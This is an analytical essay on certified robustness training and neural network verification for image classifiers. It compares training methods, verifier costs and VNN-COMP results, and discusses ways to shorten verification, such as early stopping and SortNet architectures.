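Researchers who train with mixed losses can put little weight on the bounds because they expect a complete verifier to compensate later. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to rely less on this and to design certified-training methods that produce networks verifiable with little compute. They criticise the use of ever longer time limits to certify a few more images, and cite the SABR and MTL-IBP papers as examples.

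Their reasons are that the computation may leave only groups with large computing facilities able to make fair comparisons, and that much shorter cutoffs are enough to tell how well training methods perform. Konstantin Kaulen, proposing a benchmark for the 2026 verification competition, added that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing.

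There are also three reasons to keep relying on complete verifiers. A developer verifies a finished network once, before anyone uses it, so the delay does not affect users. Training with less weight on the bounds keeps more standard accuracy. And verifiers improve, so a later one may prove the same network robust on images that are undecided today.

### One evaluation or many

At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, verifying an average MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 costs about $330. That is a minor expense for a company that will use the network for a year, though it has to pay again whenever it retrains the network.

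A researcher pays for verification far more often, because comparing training methods means verifying many networks. One way to save money is to test a random sample of 1,000 images, which would cost about $33 per network and give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that MTL-IBP beats IBP at this radius, but not to distinguish MTL-IBP from SABR.

The argument fails for a system that needs a certificate for every new image, which has to use fast bounds in any case.

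### How much accuracy depends on the search

Kaulen and colleagues retrained published CIFAR-10 networks in their own code and checked all four methods with CROWN, which does no splitting. Their results show how well each method does without a complete verifier. All figures are percentages.

| Radius | Training | Standard | Certified by CROWN | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.04 | 50.09 | 68.76 |
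| 2/255 | SABR | 79.66 | 46.29 | 64.06 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.35 | 53.21 | 57.50 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.26 | 53.97 | 57.82 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.34 | 32.33 | 38.06 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 51.67 | 34.47 | 38.77 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.04 | 33.63 | 36.93 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.83 | 33.13 | 35.68 |

At 2/255, for someone who can run only CROWN, switching from MTL-IBP to CROWN-IBP training raises certified accuracy by 3.9 points but lowers standard accuracy by 12.8. With a complete verifier, MTL-IBP is better on both measures. De Palma and colleagues certified 63.24% of images on the original MTL-IBP network, while no verifier could certify more than 57.82% on this CROWN-IBP network.

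Better tuning has since weakened this argument. One of Kaulen and colleagues' CROWN-IBP networks has 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 79.87% and 64.54% for one of their MTL-IBP networks. The mixed loss is ahead by about 3.5 points on each measure, but the selected CROWN-IBP networks took 43% less time to verify on average. However, these certified accuracies all come from α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, so they are better evidence for choosing a loss that makes complete verification easier than for giving it up.

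On TinyImageNet, mixed losses have a larger advantage, and it depends much less on branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues list best certified accuracies of 30.67% for MTL-IBP, 22.20% for CROWN-IBP and 21.60% for IBP, all with α,β-CROWN. De Palma and colleagues' older MTL-IBP network reached 23.65% with CROWN and IBP bounds alone. Researchers could therefore stop using branch and bound on this dataset and still benefit from mixed losses.

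At 8/255, the retrained SABR network has higher standard accuracy and higher certified accuracy with CROWN than the IBP network. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is the only one of the three main benchmark settings where accuracy is a strong reason to use complete verification.

### Short cutoffs and small research groups

The finding that short cutoffs preserve the comparison between methods is good evidence against routinely running every network for 1,000 seconds per image. It is weaker evidence against complete verifiers, because α,β-CROWN with a 100-second cutoff still uses branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues still recommend long cutoffs for final results.

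Long runs, however, use computation inefficiently. On the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, raising the cutoff from 100 to 1,000 seconds took an average of at least 530 extra seconds of computation for each newly settled image, and some of those images were not robust.

Shorter cutoffs also address much of the concern about small groups. With a 100-second cutoff, verifying those ten networks takes 208 hours, slightly less than the 237 hours spent searching for their training settings. On TinyImageNet, even with a 1,000-second cutoff, complete verification takes about a quarter of the combined time for tuning and verification. A group that lacks the compute for tuning would still be excluded if everyone switched to CROWN.

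### Sixty instances at the 2026 competition

Kaulen's competition benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, tests whether verifiers are getting better at exactly these problems. It uses six MTL-IBP networks, on which between about 1% and 14% of test images had timed out. Kaulen grouped each network's test images by how long α,β-CROWN had needed with its standard settings, then sampled ten:

- two that took up to 10 seconds
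- two that took between 10 and 100 seconds
- three that took between 100 and 1,000 seconds
- three that were still undecided at 1,000 seconds

The 60 instances therefore include 18 earlier timeouts and 42 images that α,β-CROWN had already settled. Ladner and colleagues report the following results.

| Tool | Proved robust | Refuted | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
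| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

α,β-CROWN settled four fewer instances than it had before the competition. It had less time, since the time limits averaged six minutes per instance, and it ran on an A10G, a much weaker GPU than the H100s that Kaulen and colleagues used for their own experiments. The total therefore doesn't show whether the verifier itself had improved.

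The earlier timeouts would be more informative, but the published results do not mark them. They are probably the last three instances in each group of ten, because the listed running times within each group mostly rise in the order of Kaulen's four categories. If so, the tools together settled between three and seven of the 18.

At least two of these were counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found the first in about 12 seconds and vibecheck in about two. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that does no branch and bound, found it in 31 seconds without a GPU. Only vibecheck found the second, in about four seconds. On these two images, 1,000 seconds of search had evidently missed counterexamples that a different attack could find within seconds.

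Trying several attacks before starting a long search could therefore save a lot of time, though it could not raise certified accuracy.

If the list follows Kaulen's categories, no tool settled six of the instances that α,β-CROWN had originally settled in 100 to 1,000 seconds. This suggests that many results on these networks still depend on long runs or powerful hardware.

SuperSimple proved none of the 60 instances, but this does not show that all of them need splitting. Vibecheck proved several in about one second, so fast bounds may have been enough for those. SuperSimple may have failed on them because it was too slow without a GPU.

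The fastest verifier varied by instance. α,β-CROWN proved one instance in 15 seconds, while vibecheck took 70. On another, α,β-CROWN took 181 seconds and vibecheck took 75. Running both would have settled at least 39 instances, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN alone.

### Whether faster verifiers will remove the problem

A verifier that runs twice as fast can bound twice as many cases before the cutoff. If no case closes early, this allows only one more level of splitting, and a tenfold speed-up allows about three more, since 2³ = 8. A tenfold speed-up would have the same effect on results as raising the cutoff from 100 to 1,000 seconds, which settles at most 7.5% more images on the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255.

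Tighter bounds can help far more than speed because they settle cases near the top of the search tree, which eliminates all the subproblems below them. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the α,β-CROWN team reports a new technique that greatly reduces the number of subproblems on hard instances. The technique cut problem size and total running time by more than half in verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system returns to a stable state.

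It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to CNN7. The Lyapunov benchmark in the 2026 competition has six inputs, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck both settled all 80 of its instances.

Vibecheck gives some reason to expect faster progress. After two months of development with an AI coding agent, it settled only five fewer of Kaulen's instances than a verifier that builds on years of research. Its developers say its branch-and-bound solver may be new, but a large drop in verification time would require better bounds or splits than existing tools produce.

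Even much better verifiers may lead mainly to more accurate networks that take just as long to verify. The best α depends on the verifier, so a stronger one would let researchers lower α or widen the network until verification became slow again. The standard CNN7 in Kaulen's benchmark has 83.54% standard accuracy at 2/255, 3.4 points more than De Palma and colleagues' network from 2023, but verification still times out on 6.6% of images.

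That would still be a benefit. But technical progress can make these evaluations computationally practical only if researchers also stop training networks at the limit of what verifiers can handle.

### Stopping runs that will time out

In the meantime, researchers can avoid spending the full cutoff on images that the verifier will not settle. Kaulen, König and Hoos developed a method that predicts timeouts during the run:

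1. Run the verifier to the cutoff on a set of training instances and record its progress every ten seconds.
2. For each ten-second checkpoint, train a classifier to predict which instances will time out. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees.
3. On a new instance, pause the verifier every ten seconds and apply the classifier for that checkpoint.
4. Stop the run if the predicted probability of a timeout exceeds 99%. Otherwise continue.

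Some of the classifier's inputs are fixed from the start, such as the first lower bound, the number of unstable ReLUs and the smallest margin that an attack found. Others change during the search, including the current bounds, the depth of the search tree and the fraction of its branches already proved. An instance with a very low bound and few proved branches after one minute is unlikely to finish within ten minutes.

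Kaulen, König and Hoos simulated the method on recorded runs with a 600-second cutoff. Among instances still running after ten seconds, it correctly flagged 84% of timeouts on average and wrongly flagged 5% of the instances the verifier would have solved. The table shows some of the results for α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Hours, full runs | Hours, early stopping | Settled, full runs | Settled, early stopping |
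|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 residual network | 24.73 | 4.91 | 361 | 360 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 14.63 | 4.54 | 421 | 421 |
| CIFAR-10 residual network (ResNet 2B) | 15.16 | 4.30 | 619 | 619 |
| CIFAR-10 networks from the 2021 competition (Oval21) | 50.47 | 7.57 | 210 | 207 |
| Small MNIST convolutional network | 1.26 | 1.00 | 979 | 969 |

The first two networks are the most relevant because their training combined a PGD loss with a CROWN-IBP loss. Early stopping saved 80% of the time on the first and 69% on the second, and lost one result across the two. On the small MNIST network, it saved about 16 minutes but lost ten results. Only one instance had timed out on that network, so the classifiers had almost no timeouts to learn from.

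These savings don't include the time needed to collect training data. In the simulation, each classifier was trained on four fifths of the instances in the same benchmark, all of which had been run without early stopping. On a test set of 10,000 images, a researcher could instead run the first 1,000 without early stopping, train the classifiers on those results, and apply them to the rest.

For the standard CNN7 in Kaulen's benchmark at 2/255, timeouts alone take about 183 GPU-hours. If the method recognised 84% of the timeouts among the last 9,000 images after an average of 50 seconds, it would save about 131 of those hours. But if a tenth of all images took more than ten seconds to settle and the method wrongly stopped 5% of them, certified accuracy would fall by up to half a percentage point. That loss is acceptable when choosing training settings, but it is as large as many of the differences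 between published methods.

### Choosing the verifier's settings

α,β-CROWN has many settings, including how long it optimises each bound, which splitting rule it uses and whether it adds cutting planes. Poor choices can waste a lot of time. Automated configuration treats these settings like the training settings of a network. A search program tries different combinations on sample instances and keeps those that settle the most instances or take the least time.

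Kaulen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaulen and Hoos that applied this approach to α,β-CROWN. They also cite earlier work that configured several mixed-integer solvers so that one could succeed where another was slow.

Researchers could tune the verifier separately for each training method, with the same amount of computing time for each, instead of keeping the default settings as they did in their own comparison. This would test each method with a verifier suited to its networks, but it would complicate the evaluation and require extra work.

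Tuning also makes competition results harder to apply elsewhere, because developers can supply different settings for each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues list less tool tuning as a goal for future competitions. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning. It settled 20 of Kaulen's 60 instances, about half as many as α,β-CROWN, though the two differ in many ways besides tuning.

### Training for fewer unstable ReLUs

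Developers can also make the search shorter through training. Xiao and colleagues, who sped up verification by stabilising ReLUs in 2018, added a penalty for each ReLU based on the lower bound l and upper bound u on its input:

penalty = −tanh(1 + l·u)

The product l·u is negative when a ReLU is unstable and positive when both bounds have the same sign. For a ReLU with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the penalty is −0.24. If training shifts both bounds up by 1, the ReLU becomes stable and the penalty falls to −0.98.

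A tool called Relusplitter shows how much stability can matter, because it changes a network's ReLUs without changing its output. Ladner and colleagues explain that it replaces stable neurons with unstable ones to create harder problems for verifiers. A simple identity shows how this is possible. A ReLU whose input s lies between 1 and 3 is always active and outputs s, which can also be written as

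s = 2 + relu(s − 2) − relu(2 − s)

Both new ReLUs are unstable. At s = 2 the true value is 2, but the triangle relaxation allows any value from 1.5 to 2.5. The network's predictions and true robustness are unchanged, but its bounds are looser. Still, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 120 instances in the Relusplitter benchmark, so the best verifiers can handle a fair amount of this added difficulty.

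Unlike Relusplitter, a ReLU penalty during training changes what the network computes. Too strong a penalty makes the network almost linear around each training image, which may reduce its accuracy. IBP losses already discourage unstable ReLUs, so adding a penalty to MTL-IBP may have much the same effect as raising α. The penalty would be worth adding only if it saved more verification time than raising α for the same loss of accuracy.

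### Architectures that need no search

SortNet, introduced in 2022, avoids the search by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. A neuron in its basic design adds a constant to each input, takes absolute values, sorts the results by size and computes a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

None of these steps can increase the largest change. If no input to a layer changes by more than ε, no output does either, and the same holds for the whole network. Each class score can therefore move by at most ε, and the margin can shrink by at most 2ε. The network is certainly robust at an image if

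margin > 2ε

At ε = 8/255, the margin has to exceed 16/255, or about 0.063. Checking this takes a single forward pass, so the result doesn't depend on a time limit or on how fast the GPU is.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet reached 40.39% certified accuracy without any search, almost five points more than the 35.44% for De Palma and colleagues' 2023 MTL-IBP network. This supports Kaulen and colleagues' view that researchers should look for better training methods at large radii, where progress has stalled, instead of verifying existing networks for longer.

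At 2/255, SortNet reached 56.94% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 63.24% with branch and bound. But CROWN and IBP bounds alone certify 51.35% on that MTL-IBP network, and CROWN-IBP bounds certify at most 54.86% on any of the CTBench networks. Without branch and bound, SortNet therefore does better than any of these networks.

At 2/255, complete verification adds about twelve points to the MTL-IBP network's result, which puts it about six points above SortNet's. The lead grows to nine points with the standard CNN7 from Kaulen's benchmark, which reaches 66.04%. Part of that increase comes from better tuning of MTL-IBP, and SortNet's figure is from 2022, so similar tuning of SortNet might narrow the gap.
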